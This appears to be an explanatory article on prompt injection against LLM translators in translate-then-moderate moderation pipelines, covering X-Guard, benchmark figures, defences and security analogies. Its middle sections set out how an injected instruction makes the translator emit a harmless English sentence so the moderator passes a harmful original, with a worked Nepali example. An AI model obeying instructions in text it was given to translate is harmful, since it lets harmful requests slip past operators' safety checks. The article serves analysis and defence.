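# Prompt injection against LLM translators in content moderation pipelines

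## What is a translate-then-moderate pipeline, and why do developers use one?

A translate-then-moderate pipeline is a safety system that translates a message, usually into English, and uses the translation to decide whether to allow the message. Developers place these pipelines in front of chatbots and other applications built on large language models (LLMs). Users of these applications write in many languages, but most data and tools for recognising harmful text are in English. Translating messages into English means developers do not need to build a separate safety filter for each language.

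The design has a weakness when the translator is an LLM. An LLM follows instructions written in ordinary language, so a user can write a message that tells the translator to output a harmless English sentence instead of a translation. If the translator complies, the safety check approves the harmless sentence and the system passes on the original message. This is a case of *prompt injection*, in which text supplied as data makes a language model follow instructions its operator did not give.

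### One message through the pipeline

The pipeline uses three models. The *translator* translates the message into English. The *moderator*, which may be a small classifier or another language model, reads the translation and passes or blocks the message. The *target model* receives messages that pass and answers them. In a chat application, the target model is the chatbot.

Suppose someone asks a chatbot, in Nepali, how to kill the ants in their kitchen. A language detector identifies the message as Nepali and routes it to the translator, which returns "How do I kill the ants in my kitchen?" The moderator labels the English question safe, despite the word "kill". The system then sends the original Nepali message, not the translation, to the target model, which replies in Nepali.

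The target model receives the original message because answers based on a translation would usually be worse. Translation loses tone and detail, and current chatbots handle many languages directly. The moderator and the target model therefore work from different texts. If x is the message, T the translator, M the moderator and A the target model, the safety decision is M(T(x)) and the answer is A(x). The moderator has no access to x except through T, so the check is only as good as the match in meaning between T(x) and x.

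### X-Guard, a working example

Upadhayay and Behzadan (2025) built a system of this kind in *X-Guard* and published its models and data. X-Guard supplies the translator and the moderator. A developer attaches it to a target model and can also run that model's replies through it. A detection module first identifies the language. English text goes straight to the moderator, and everything else goes to the translator. The translator works piece by piece through messages that mix several languages, a known trick for getting harmful questions past a filter.

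The translator is a version of mBART-50, an open model, that translates 49 languages into English. Upadhayay and Behzadan suspected that mBART-50 had been trained on little harmful text and would translate such text badly, so they trained it further on a million examples, made by running about 39,000 chatbot responses through Google Cloud Translation. This extended it to 132 languages. Its BLEU score, which measures word overlap with a reference translation from 0 to 100, rose from 22.56 to 39.72 in the languages it already supported and from 3.62 to a still low 19.07 in the new ones.

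The moderator is a version of Qwen 2.5 with 3 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. It was trained on about 100,000 texts labelled by a panel of LLMs and moderation tools. A text counted as unsafe if at least two panel members classified it as unsafe. For each English text, the moderator writes a short assessment, a verdict of safe or unsafe, and then a code for the type of harm.

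To test X-Guard, Upadhayay and Behzadan translated 500 chatbot responses into 132 languages, producing more than 65,000 test items. The moderator was right 97.20% of the time on English text, but its accuracy fell to 70.38% across the 132 languages. Both tests used the same moderator model, but the text it received was different. Upadhayay and Behzadan traced the low scores in several languages to specific translation failures, and they list the extra "point of failure" that translation adds among the limitations of their design. Some of the 27-point drop may be an artefact of the test, since the foreign-language items were themselves machine translations and could have lost meaning before X-Guard processed them.

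Upadhayay and Behzadan also compared X-Guard with Llama Guard 3, an 8-billion-parameter moderator from Meta that reads the original language. X-Guard did better in German, Hindi, Portuguese and Thai, and worse in French, Italian and Spanish. Its French score was oddly low, at 70.40% against Llama Guard's 87.20%, given that machine translation handles French very well. On 100 prompts that mixed languages, X-Guard scored 83% and Llama Guard 62%. Upadhayay and Behzadan call the system a proof of concept, which fits these results. As far as the paper describes them, none of the test items contained instructions aimed at the translator, so X-Guard's losses reflect ordinary translation errors.

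### What translation buys

A toxicity classifier needs thousands of examples that people have labelled as toxic or harmless. English has plenty of these, but most languages have few or none. Some newer moderators read the original language. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026) mentions two, reported to cover 17 and 119 languages, but even these were trained largely on machine-translated English data.

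The most thorough comparison of the two approaches comes from Meta. *Translate, then Detect* (2025) covers 17 languages and 27 pipelines, assembled from five translation systems and nine toxicity classifiers. It sorts the pipelines into three groups:

- The first group classifies the message in its original language, with a classifier trained on data of the same kind, such as French social media posts for French social media posts. The study calls this in-distribution.
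- The second group also classifies the original, but with a classifier trained on something else, such as French video comments. This is the out-of-distribution case, and the usual one, because matching data rarely exists.
- The third group translates the message into English and uses an English classifier.

The study scores the pipelines by AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. A classifier gives each message a number, higher for more toxic, and whoever runs it has to choose a threshold t above which it flags a message. Each threshold gives a true positive rate, TPR(t), which is the share of toxic messages flagged, and a false positive rate, FPR(t), which is the share of harmless messages flagged. Lowering the threshold raises both. Plotting one against the other over all thresholds draws a curve, and the AUC is the area under it:

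AUC = ∫₀¹ TPR(t) dFPR(t)

The AUC is also the probability that a randomly chosen toxic message scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. For example, if two toxic messages score 0.9 and 0.4, and three harmless ones score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the toxic message scores higher in five of the six toxic-harmless pairs, so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. A perfect classifier has an AUC of 1, and random guessing gives 0.5.

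The table gives the best AUC that each approach reached in each language, ordered by how much translation helped.

| Language | Original text, out-of-distribution classifier | Translated into English | Original text, in-distribution classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ukrainian | 0.64 | 0.85 | – |
| Turkish | 0.75 | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| German | 0.67 | 0.82 | 0.81 |
| Portuguese | 0.69 | 0.79 | – |
| Italian | 0.78 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
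| Thai | 0.57 | 0.67 | – |
| French | 0.79 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Russian | 0.81 | 0.90 | 0.97 |
| Malayalam | 0.38 | 0.45 | – |
| Telugu | 0.43 | 0.49 | – |
| Spanish | 0.88 | 0.91 | 0.92 |
| Kannada | 0.42 | 0.45 | – |
| Tamil | 0.42 | 0.44 | – |
| Hebrew | 0.44 | 0.44 | – |
| Hindi | 0.46 | 0.44 | – |
| Arabic | 0.92 | 0.89 | – |
| Amharic | – | 0.99 | 0.88 |

Translation beat the out-of-distribution classifiers in 13 of the 16 languages where the study could compare them, and it beat the in-distribution classifiers in three of seven.

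The count of 13 somewhat overstates the benefit of translation. In Malayalam, Telugu, Kannada and Tamil, the translated pipeline wins with an AUC below 0.5, which is worse than guessing, so neither approach produced a working moderator. Those four languages and Hindi all come from one dataset, which may be at fault. The figures are also the best of several combinations, and translation had more combinations to choose from. When both approaches used the same classifier, translation won in 12 of 16. Even so, translation gives a clear gain in nine languages. A developer with no labelled Ukrainian data can raise AUC from 0.64 to 0.85 by adding an off-the-shelf translator, which is a good reason to use one.

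The gains were larger in languages with more text on the web and better machine translation. Translation could therefore widen the gap between well-served and badly served languages, according to the study.

A moderator's label can depend on whether a post is translated and which translator is used. In *Unseen Harm*, Kara-Isitt, Khosla and Swift (2026) had five LLMs label the same social media posts as hateful, offensive or normal, once in Urdu script and once in the model's own English translation. Depending on the model, between 2.4% and 9.9% of posts got a harmful label in English and a normal one in Urdu. This is some evidence for translating, although the measure does not establish which label was right. The researchers then had three of the models label 125 posts as translated by Google Translate and by Meta's NLLB-200. Each model gave both translations of a post the same label only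 77% to 86% of the time.

The practice appears to be common. *Tutoring Large Language Models to be Domain-adaptive, Precise and Safe* (2026) lists translating queries into English before applying moderation filters among the usual "bridging strategies" for other languages, and warns that translation can distort the classification. The idea is newer for guards that monitor AI agents, which carry out tasks as well as answer questions. *Language Is a Security Surface for Agent Guards* (2026) lists it as an untested candidate for reducing false alarms in languages other than English.

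### Three kinds of translator

Whether a message can give the translator orders depends in large part on what sort of model the translator is.

A *dedicated translation model*, such as mBART-50 or NLLB-200, learns only to map text from one language to another. Its input is the source text and a language code, with no instruction to translate, so a developer cannot ask it for a formal tone or explain that the text is a legal contract.

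A *general-purpose LLM* translates in response to a prompt. The prompt in the Urdu study, for instance, described the model as a professional translator and included instructions to keep the post's tone, intensity and meaning without softening them, and to reply only with the English translation. The post came after these instructions. Both are natural language, and the model processes them together.

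A *translation-tuned LLM* is a general-purpose model that has been trained further on translation. *Tower+* (Rei, Guerreiro and colleagues, 2025) describes a typical recipe of more pretraining, then fine-tuning on worked examples, then training on preferences between outputs, then reinforcement learning. Each stage also included programming, mathematics and general instruction-following so that the model would keep those abilities. Tuning generally improves translation. Google tuned its Gemma 3 model to make TranslateGemma, which lowered the largest size's error score from 1.63 to 1.19 for English to German and from 6.40 to 4.61 for English to Estonian (Finkelstein, Caswell and colleagues, *TranslateGemma Technical Report*, 2026). In *Open Machine Translation for Esperanto* (2026), however, the translation-tuned LLMs did worse than a general-purpose one, perhaps because tuning on a few large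 languages had reduced their ability in others.

Tuned models still take instructions in natural language, and their developers keep it that way because customers want to supply a glossary, or to have the text of a web page translated with its code left intact. In *North Small Translate*, a report on the AI company Cohere's translation model, Kocmi, Bérard and colleagues (2026) found that training with one fixed phrasing of the request made the model too dependent on that phrasing, so they trained it on a wide variety of instructions. Tencent's *Hy-MT3* (2026) includes a test of 7,344 samples that measures how well a translator follows constraints like a glossary. A good result does not show whether the model can also ignore instructions inside the text it translates.

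Kocmi and colleagues write that machine translation has "almost fully transitioned" to LLMs. The main reason is that LLMs translate better. *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (2025), which covers the field's yearly competition, places Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3 in the top five for English to Swedish. The highest-ranked of the anonymised online translation services came thirteenth. In 2026 Tencent's largest model, which covered 102 languages, averaged 88.5 out of 100 on its developers' own metric, against 71.1 for Microsoft Translator.

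The size of the lead depends on the scoring method. Using an LLM as judge on the WMT 2026 texts, Kocmi and colleagues give Cohere's model 83.6, DeepL 81.4 and Google Translate 68.2. On an older test set, scored with the neural metric xCOMET, the three are within about a point of one another and Cohere's model comes last. Cohere used LLM judges to select training data and to reward the model during training, so the first comparison probably favours Cohere's model.

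The results in *Translate, then Detect* also favor LLM translators for moderation. In all 17 languages, the best translated pipeline used an LLM as translator, most often GPT-4o. This is partly because the study tested four LLMs and only one dedicated translation model, NLLB-200. Still, the study advises practitioners to treat LLM translation followed by a conventional classifier as the baseline to beat. Developers who follow that advice will be using a translator that accepts instructions. X-Guard's developers had chosen one that does not, although their paper gives language coverage as the reason and does not discuss injection.

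### Translators that refuse

An LLM translator may decline to translate harmful text, a problem that dedicated translation models rarely have, because developers train most general-purpose LLMs to decline harmful requests. A moderation pipeline necessarily gives its translator some harmful text.

*Translate, then Detect* measured how often Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a general-purpose LLM with safety training, refused to translate. An output counted as a refusal if a separate classifier gave a probability above 95%. After the researchers fine-tuned the model on TowerBlocks, a set of translation examples, the refusal rate fell in every language. Human annotators checked a sample of the flagged cases in five languages and found that the tuned model had translated all of them. They also found that the classifier was unreliable in places. Only 40% of the Levantine Arabic outputs it had flagged were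 real refusals, so the untuned model's refusal rate in that language is probably overstated.

Tuning also improved moderation, but unevenly. AUC rose in 11 of 17 languages, mainly those with plenty of web text, and fell in some low-resource languages.

When an LLM refuses to translate a threat, a moderator that reads only the refusal sees polite, harmless text and has nothing to flag. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes a similar problem in creating training data for a multilingual moderator. The developers were using LLMs to translate harmful English examples into other languages. One model refused in Swahili, and a filter that searched for English refusal phrases let the refusal through under a harmless label. Other translations softened the harmful request, so the developers added a second check for intent.

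Estimates of how often LLMs refuse to translate harmful text differ widely. *Aligning Large Language Models to Low-Resource Languages through LLM-Based Selective Translation* (2025) describes refusals as frequent enough that the researchers sent all their unsafe examples to Google Cloud's translation service, which typically translates them. Chu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding LLM Behavior When Encountering User-Supplied Harmful Content in Harmless Tasks*, gave nine LLMs 1,357 harmful passages to translate. On average, 51% of the outputs were harmful, meaning the model had translated the passage. The other 49% include refusals, but also any harmful translations that the automatic checker missed. Across all the tasks in that study, Llama 3 was the least likely to process harmful material.

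In the Urdu study, by contrast, refusals were rare. Kara-Isitt and colleagues excluded 29 refusals from roughly 22,800 translations, two of them from a hosted version of Llama 3.1 8B. They instructed the models in the prompt not to soften anything, and their material was abusive posts, whereas Chu and colleagues also used passages on subjects such as self-harm and violence. Either difference could explain the gap, so a developer would have to measure refusals with their own prompt and traffic.

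### Where prompt injection comes from

When the translator refuses, it is responding to the text instead of translating it. It can also respond by following instructions in the text, and the first well-known demonstration of this used a translation prompt.

In September 2022, Riley Goodside posted experiments with GPT-3, an early LLM from OpenAI. In one, Goodside asked the model to translate some English text into French. The text was an instruction to ignore that request and output a particular mocking phrase, and GPT-3 output the phrase. It did so again after Goodside added a warning to the prompt that the text might contain such instructions and that the model must not follow them.

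The next day the programmer Willison (2022), in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, argued that this was a security hole and named it prompt injection. He attributed it to the way developers built applications on GPT-3. They wrote a fixed prompt, appended whatever the user had typed, and sent the result to the model as a single string. He compared this to SQL injection, an old flaw in which a program pastes a user's text into a database command, so that a carefully written user name can delete a table. Developers can reliably prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the data separately. Willison hoped for a similar fix for language models, but in April 2023 he added a note to the post saying that this looked extremely difficult, if not impossible, given how models worked at the time.

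*A test suite of prompt injection attacks for LLM-based machine translation* (Miceli-Barone and Sun, 2024) describes the general form of the vulnerable design, in which a system inserts its input into a prompt template, sends the full prompt to an LLM and extracts the answer from the response. The paper's basic test places an instruction before a question, telling the model to answer the question instead of translating it. The part of a message that addresses the translator in this way is the *injected instruction*. If the translator follows it, and the output replaces or omits the meaning of the source, the output is a *false translation*. How often models follow injected instructions varies widely with the model and the wording.

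Prompt injection does little damage in a plain translation app. In *Prompt injection*, Willison (2023) made his own example app rewrite a sentence in pirate English and remarked that this had done little harm. He wrote that tricking an application is not a crisis if only the person who typed the input sees the output. That reasoning does not cover a translate-then-moderate pipeline, because the translator's output goes to the moderator, which relies on it to decide what reaches the target model.

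## How does an instruction in the text mislead the moderator?

An attacker who can dictate the translation in a translate-then-moderate pipeline can get a harmful message through without having to fool the moderator, because they can make the translated text harmless.

### The attack in symbols

As before, the pipeline releases A(x), the target model's answer to the message x, only if the moderator M passes the translation T(x). Let h(y) be 1 if the operator would want to block text y and 0 otherwise. The pipeline makes a dangerous mistake when h(x) = 1 and M passes T(x).

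Now suppose the moderator is perfect, so that it passes a text y exactly when h(y) = 0. The condition for a dangerous mistake becomes:

h(x) = 1 and h(T(x)) = 0

M no longer appears in it. The remaining mistakes are the cases where the original is harmful and the translation is not, and improving the moderator cannot remove them. The translator can still make errors, such as translating "aunt" as "uncle", without affecting safety, as long as h(T(x)) = h(x).

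Suppose a user asks in Nepali how to poison a neighbour's dog, and adds a sentence telling the translator to write an English question about dog food instead. If the translator complies, the moderator receives the question about dog food and correctly labels it safe. The pipeline then sends the chatbot the original Nepali message, which still includes the question about poisoning the dog.

Other moderation systems also judge one text and forward another. *SelfGrader* (2026), a paper on detecting jailbreaks (attempts to talk a model out of its safety rules), describes a guard that builds a query ψ(P) from the user's message P, scores ψ(P), and forwards P if the score is acceptable. If ψ is a fixed template wrapped around P, then ψ(P) still contains the whole message, but if ψ is an LLM translator, it may omit the message's content entirely.

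*Formalizing and Benchmarking Prompt Injection Attacks and Defenses* (2023) distinguishes an application's target task, the job it is meant to do, from the injected task, which an attacker makes it do instead. In the dog example, the target task is to translate the Nepali message and the injected task is to write a question about dog food.

That question is harmless, and the attacker uses it only to get past the moderator. *On Task, Off Track* (2026) distinguishes the injected instruction from the outcome the attacker seeks. In this attack, the attacker instructs one model to write a harmless sentence in order to get a harmful answer from another. A filter that looks for instructions to do something harmful could therefore miss this one.

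The attack also has features of both common categories of prompt injection, direct and indirect. *SoK* (2026), a systematic study of prompt injection, calls an injection direct if the attacker puts it in the user's message and indirect if it arrives in other material, such as a web page or a tool's output. A model should follow the user's message and treat the other material only as data. In the pipeline, the same text is data for the translator and a user's message for the target model.

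### Three conditions for success

A false translation is of no use to the attacker unless a harmful answer follows. *SelfGrader* counts a jailbreak as successful only if a judge finds that the system's final response is a success for the attacker. By that standard, the attack on a pipeline has to meet three conditions:

1. The translator follows the injected instruction and produces a false translation.
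2. The moderator passes the false translation.
3. The target model, given the original message, acts on the harmful part of it.

The chance of success is the product of three probabilities, each taken on the assumption that the earlier conditions hold. As an illustration, with invented numbers, suppose the translator complies 30% of the time, the moderator passes 98% of the resulting translations, and the target model acts on 20% of the originals it then receives:

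0.30 × 0.98 × 0.20 = 0.0588, or about 5.9%

Different defences lower different factors. The table changes one factor at a time, again with invented numbers.

| Change to the pipeline | Translator complies | Moderator passes the result | Target model acts | Attack succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.30 | 0.98 | 0.20 | 5.9% |
| A translator that rarely follows instructions in its source text | 0.03 | 0.98 | 0.20 | 0.6% |
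| A check that stops half of the false translations | 0.30 | 0.49 | 0.20 | 2.9% |
| A target model that refuses more harmful requests | 0.30 | 0.98 | 0.05 | 1.5% |
| A moderator that never blocks harmless text | 0.30 | 1.00 | 0.20 | 6.0% |

Isolating the source text from the translator's instructions lowers the first factor, as does using a dedicated translation model. Verifying the translation lowers the second factor. Methods include quality estimation, which scores a translation against its source, and round-trip translation, which translates the output back and compares the result with the original. A second moderator that reads the original language also lowers this factor. Safety training for the target model lowers the third factor, as does forwarding the translation in place of the original. Filtering the target model's replies has the same effect on the final result.

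In the last row, a better moderator makes the attack slightly more likely to succeed. The original moderator blocked 2% of false translations only because it sometimes misclassified harmless text as harmful. A moderator without those errors passes every harmless false translation.

A single success rate also understates the risk from a persistent attacker. At 5.9% per attempt, an attacker who made ten independent attempts would have about a 45% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts are not independent. A message that fails once may keep failing for the same reason, but an attacker can also learn from failures. *SoK* defines the attacker's goal as finding the text with the highest chance of success, and that chance can be well above the average over a fixed set of test messages.

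### Two limits on the attacker

A faithful translation includes the injected instruction along with the rest of the text. In Miceli-Barone and Sun's test suite, the reference translation for each attack, which they treat as the correct output, includes the attacker's instruction in the target language. In a moderation pipeline, the moderator would then see both the harmful request and a sentence telling a translator what to write. The request should be enough for a block, and the sentence is a sign of bad intent that few honest messages would contain.

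*AprielGuard* (2025), which presents a moderator that also looks for attacks on language models, relied on machine translation to preserve attacks in this way. It translated English test prompts into eight languages with MADLAD-400-3B-MT, a dedicated translation model, and then checked that the harmful or adversarial meaning had survived. It doesn't report how often an attack comes through intact, and it translated out of English, whereas a moderation pipeline translates into it.

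The other limit is that the target model also reads the injected instruction. It receives the whole of x, in which the sentence meant for the translator looks like any other part of the user's request. It might reply only with a question about dog food, as the instruction asks, translate the message, or refuse because the instruction looks suspicious. The attack works only if the translator follows the instruction and the target model answers the rest of the message despite it.

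There is indirect evidence that this could often go wrong for the attacker. *LLMs can be easily Confused by Instructional Distractions* (2025) tested models on jobs such as translating, paraphrasing and proofreading, using input that itself looked like a task, such as a maths problem, and found them easy to confuse. However, a chatbot that receives a user's message has no rewriting job to be distracted from. Miceli-Barone and Sun's tests end with the translator's output, so they don't measure how often a target model would be diverted.

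If diversion is common, the third probability in the worked example is lower under attack than when the same harmful request is sent on its own. A developer who estimates this probability by sending plain harmful requests to the target model would then overstate the risk.

### Six outcomes of translation

Translator outputs fall into six groups by what happens to the source's meaning. The last column gives the likely result when the original message is harmful and an accurate moderator is the only check.

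| Outcome | What the moderator receives | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Faithful | The harmful request in English, with any injected instruction | Blocked |
| Replaced | A harmless sentence unrelated to the request | Passed |
| Partly omitted | A fluent translation without the harmful part | Passed |
| Answered | A reply to the message, sometimes with a translation of it | Depends on the reply |
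| Refused | A statement that the translator will not translate the text | Passed, unless the system recognises refusals |
| Garbled | Nonsense, blank output or untranslated text | Unpredictable |

The output is a false translation if an injected instruction caused the translator to lose meaning by replacing the message, omitting part of it, or answering it instead of translating it. Partial omission is probably the hardest of these to notice, because most of the output is a real translation of the source.

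*Answered* messages are the best studied. In *Scaling Behavior of Machine Translation with Large Language Models*, an earlier paper by the same two researchers, Sun and Miceli-Barone (2024) put an instruction before each of 817 English questions and their translations, telling the model to answer the question. BLEU, which measures word overlap with a reference translation, was a poor way to detect failures. For a question about films banned in Australia, a good translation scored 23, while a sentence answering that no films are banned there scored 39 because it shared more wording with the reference. The researchers instead counted how many outputs ended in a question mark, which they acknowledge is crude because a failed translation can also end in one.

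Google Translate has shown the same behaviour. Google moved the service to its Gemini models in late 2025, and in February 2026 The Decoder's *The new Gemini-based Google Translate can be hacked with simple words* reported that it would answer some questions if the user added an instruction to do so. In an example from the LessWrong post *Prompt injection in Google Translate reveals base model behaviors behind task-specific fine-tuning*, the service correctly translated a question about whether it was conscious, then added "Yes".

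The translator followed the injected instruction, but that output still conveyed the question to the moderator, so an attacker who wanted to hide the question would have gained nothing. An answer can also expose a harmful message by being harmful itself. If someone asks how to make a poison and the translator explains how, the moderator sees harmful text and should block the message.

A message can be *refused* even when there is no attacker. *When the Gold Standard isn't Necessarily Standard* (2025), a study of translating internet users' informal text, found that Llama 3.1 8B refused up to 3% of requests under a plain prompt. It refused up to 8% when the prompt included detailed guidelines, probably because these included an instruction to preserve profanity. A developer who writes a prompt to stop the translator from softening abuse may therefore get more refusals.

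*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) points out that an agent that refuses everything may suffer fewer successful attacks, although it fails to do the user's task. Refusing may not protect a moderation pipeline in this way, because the moderator can pass the translator's refusal as harmless text.

*Garbled* output has several causes. Miceli-Barone and Sun found that attacks imitating a data format often made systems produce irrelevant strings that were neither translations nor answers. In the earlier paper, some models printed only white space, and some Llama 2 models copied English questions without translating them, even with no injected instruction.

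Security engineers would call a pipeline fail-open if it passes refusals and gibberish because they contain nothing harmful. *Insertion, Evasion, and Denial of Service* (Ptacek and Newsham, 1998) explains the term with the example of a crashed firewall, which lets all traffic through if it is fail-open and none if it is fail-closed.

### Telling the attack apart from other failures

Ordinary mistranslation can also turn a harmful message into a harmless one. *Toxicity-Aware Few-Shot Prompting for Low-Resource Singlish Translation* (2025), a study of Singapore's colloquial English, warns that implicit or context-dependent toxicity may disappear in translation. An attacker whose injected instruction works can choose the English translation, which the sender of an ordinary mistranslated message usually has little control over.

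*Omnilingual MT* (2026) is more reassuring about ordinary errors, but only those that add toxicity. It tested four translation systems on 207 languages and flagged fewer than 1.5% of translations as more toxic than the source. The researchers conclude that the systems reliably preserve the source's toxicity, but this figure doesn't measure how often translations lose toxicity, which is the danger for a moderation pipeline.

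Prompt injection can also target the moderator itself. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, by David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, shows how a model can treat data as an instruction. In its example, a recruiter uses an LLM to score CVs, and a candidate hides text in a CV telling the model to approve it. The candidate misleads the model that makes the judgement, so the equivalent in a moderation pipeline would be a message whose translation contains an instruction to the moderator. The moderator would then misjudge a text it had read, whereas a false translation can get past a moderator that judges every text correctly.

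Finally, some harmful requests contain no instruction to a translator and succeed just because they are in a rare language. *A Survey of Toxicity Detection and Mitigation Strategies for Multilingual Language Models* (2026) reports that safety methods which work in English routinely do worse in languages with little training data or complex word forms. A target model may answer a harmful question in such a language even though it would refuse the same question in English.

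Two controlled comparisons would help a tester separate these causes:

- **Replace the machine translation with a careful human one.** If the moderator now blocks the message, the fault lay in the translation. If it still passes the message, the moderator is at fault.
- **Remove the injected instruction and run the message again.** If the message still passes and gets a harmful answer, the attack did not depend on the instruction. Mistranslation, a weak moderator or poor safety training in that language could each explain the result.

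A model's output can vary between runs, so a tester would have to repeat both comparisons. The causes can also combine, as when a false translation gets a message past the moderator and the target model then answers it because its safety training is weak in that language.

### Two components, two readings

Computer security has older examples of a monitor and the system it protects interpreting the same input differently. Ptacek and Newsham studied network intrusion detection systems, which search copies of the traffic going to other machines for signs of attack. Data travels in packets, which both the monitor and the receiving machine have to reassemble. If the two follow slightly different rules, they end up with different data.

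Ptacek and Newsham describe two ways to exploit this. In an *insertion* attack, the monitor accepts a packet that the receiving machine rejects. The packet's extra characters break up a suspicious string, so the monitor no longer recognises it. In an *evasion* attack, the receiving machine accepts a packet that the monitor rejects, so the monitor misses its contents. They tested four of the most popular detection systems and found all four vulnerable to both attacks.

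A false translation combines the two effects, because the moderator reads a sentence that the target model never receives and misses a request that the model does receive. But the network attacks exploit differences between programs meant to follow the same technical standards, and many of those differences have simple fixes. If a monitor doesn't verify packet checksums, for example, a developer can add that check. No comparable standard defines the correct English version of a Nepali message. Prompt injection also differs from the network attacks in that the message itself contains instructions for what the translator should write.

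*Security Applications of Formal Language Theory* (Sassaman, Patterson and colleagues, 2011) generalised the problem as a *parse tree differential*, a difference in how two programs interpret the same input. In one of the paper's examples, an authority that issues security certificates reads a website's whole name, while a vulnerable browser stops at a special character in the middle. The authority approves a certificate for an attacker's site, and the browser accepts it as valid for PayPal.

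They also describe a version with a conversion step, in which one program writes a message in one format, something converts it to another, and a second program reads the result. This is the older model closest to a translate-then-moderate pipeline, where the translator does the conversion and the moderator reads the result.

Sassaman and colleagues argue that a monitor must process input the same way as its target, at least wherever an attack could enter. For sufficiently complex formats, no general procedure can decide whether two programs accept the same inputs. That result is about formal grammars and does not carry over directly to Nepali or English. The monitor and target must still agree, however, and a translate-then-moderate pipeline makes this harder because its moderator and target model receive different texts.

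### A gap between check and use

A second family of flaws, called time-of-check-to-time-of-use flaws, arises when a program checks something and then acts as if the result still holds. Bishop and Dilger (1996), in *Checking for Race Conditions in File Accesses*, give the example of a Unix program with special privileges that saves data to a user's file. The program checks that the user has permission to write to the file with a given name, then opens the file with that name. If the user makes the name point to the system's password file between the two steps, the program opens a file that it never checked.

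According to Bishop and Dilger, an attacker can exploit the flaw only if there is an interval between the check and the action that depends on it, and the attacker can invalidate the check's assumptions during that interval. The pipeline has a similar gap, since it checks T(x) and then uses x. The check depends on T(x) meaning the same as x, and an injected instruction lets the attacker break that assumption.

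The message does not change between the two steps, however. The attack doesn't depend on timing, so locking the message or running the check faster would not help. A Unix program can avoid the flaw by using a file descriptor for both steps. The descriptor refers to the file directly rather than through a name that someone can redirect, so the program checks and acts on the same file. A pipeline could similarly check and use the same text, for instance by forwarding the translation.

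### The confused deputy

A *confused deputy* is a program that an attacker tricks into misusing authority that the attacker lacks. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* describes a compiler at Tymshare, a company that sold computer time. The compiler had permission to write files in its own directory so that it could record usage statistics. Users could also name a file to receive debugging output. One user gave the name of the company's billing file, which was in the same directory, and the compiler overwrote the billing records.

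The compiler acted with authority from two sources, the user and the company, and could not keep them apart. An LLM translator is in a similar position. If it follows an injected instruction, it lets users write their own English summaries for the moderator to judge, which no operator would allow.

Hardy's solution was *capabilities*, tokens that both identify a file and give permission to write to it. The compiler would use its own capability for the statistics and one supplied by the user for the debugging output. David C recommends viewing prompt injection as a confused deputy problem. Developers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but David C calls LLMs "inherently confusable" because they only predict the next token from the text so far and have no built-in distinction between instructions and data.

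Capabilities would not solve the pipeline's problem, because a permission system can control where the translator writes but not whether the translation is true. Such a system could have stopped Hardy's compiler from writing to a file it should not have touched. But the translator sends its false translation to the moderator, which is where its output should go.

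## How often do translation models obey the text they are asked to translate, and why?

How often a translation system obeys instructions in the text depends mostly on the kind of system. In Miceli-Barone and Sun's test suite for the WMT 2024 translation competition, a sentence before each question told the system to answer the question instead of translating it. General-purpose LLMs gave an answer 46% of the time, translation-tuned LLMs 26% and commercial online services 14%. Individual systems varied far more than these averages. When translating from English into Icelandic, Llama 3 70B answered 96% of the questions and a conventional translation system answered 0.1%.

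Most published tests record whether a translator answers a question or does some other task instead of translating. In a translate-then-moderate pipeline, an attacker would instead want the translator to replace a harmful message with a harmless sentence, and none of the tests below measures that. They also leave out the moderator and the target model, so they show how often a translator complies but not how often a whole attack would succeed.

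### Why an LLM can take text for instructions

A dedicated translation model estimates the probability of a translation y, given the source text x and a code ℓ for the target language. It does so one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word:

P(y | x, ℓ) = ∏ₜ P(yₜ | y₁ … yₜ₋₁, x, ℓ)

A translation model is trained to translate everything in the source text. When that text contains a command, the correct output in the training data is the same command in another language, so the data has no examples of a command leading to anything else.

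A general-purpose LLM has no separate place for x. The application joins the operator's prompt p and the message x into one sequence, and the model continues it:

P(y | p, x) = ∏ₜ P(yₜ | p₁ … pₘ, x₁ … xₙ, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

The tokens of the prompt p and the text x enter the model in the same way, so it has to infer from wording and position where the task ends and the text begins. Its developers have also trained it on many requests where the right response was to comply. A message that contains a request can resemble those examples as closely as the operator's prompt does.

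According to the LessWrong post *Prompt injection in Google Translate reveals base model behaviors behind task-specific fine-tuning*, an LLM translator can't separate text to translate from text to obey because it has to process what a command means to translate it.

Translating a command requires processing its meaning, which makes it possible for a model to obey, but training to follow instructions is what makes obedience likely. Dedicated translation models process commands too, yet Sun and Miceli-Barone noted that mBART-50, which they used to translate their test questions, has no tendency to answer them because its developers fine-tuned it for translation and not for following instructions in general.

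On this account, an LLM with more translation training should obey instructions in its source text less, and the WMT results below fit that. In *When the Gold Standard isn't Necessarily Standard*, Tower-7B, a translation-tuned LLM, largely kept to its own translation style whatever guidelines the prompt contained. The reason may be that a model that responds so little to its operator's guidelines also responds little to instructions in the source text, although the study did not test this.

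### Mistakes without an attacker

LLMs sometimes obey a text instead of translating it, even when nobody is trying to mislead them. *LLMs can be easily Confused by Instructional Distractions* gave six LLMs 500 English texts to translate, 100 from each of five types that look like tasks. The prompt labelled the instruction and the input separately. GPT-4o judged each output using two or three yes-or-no questions, such as whether it was in the right language and whether it kept the multiple-choice options.

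| Text to translate | Correct, average of six LLMs | Correct, GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Maths problem | 86% | 96% |
| Request for computer code | 73% | 77% |
| Multiple-choice reasoning question | 62% | 72% |
| Multiple-choice question about a social stereotype | 30% | 26% |
| Passage followed by a question about it | 12% | 7% |

Across all five kinds, the models translated 53% of the texts correctly. The researchers checked the failures on passages by hand and found that in most cases the model had tried to answer the question. Failures were more common on longer passages. GPT-4o translated 31% of the shortest, which averaged 362 tokens, but only 2% of the longest, which averaged 3,007. The researchers suggest that a long passage puts too much distance between the instruction at the start and the question at the end.

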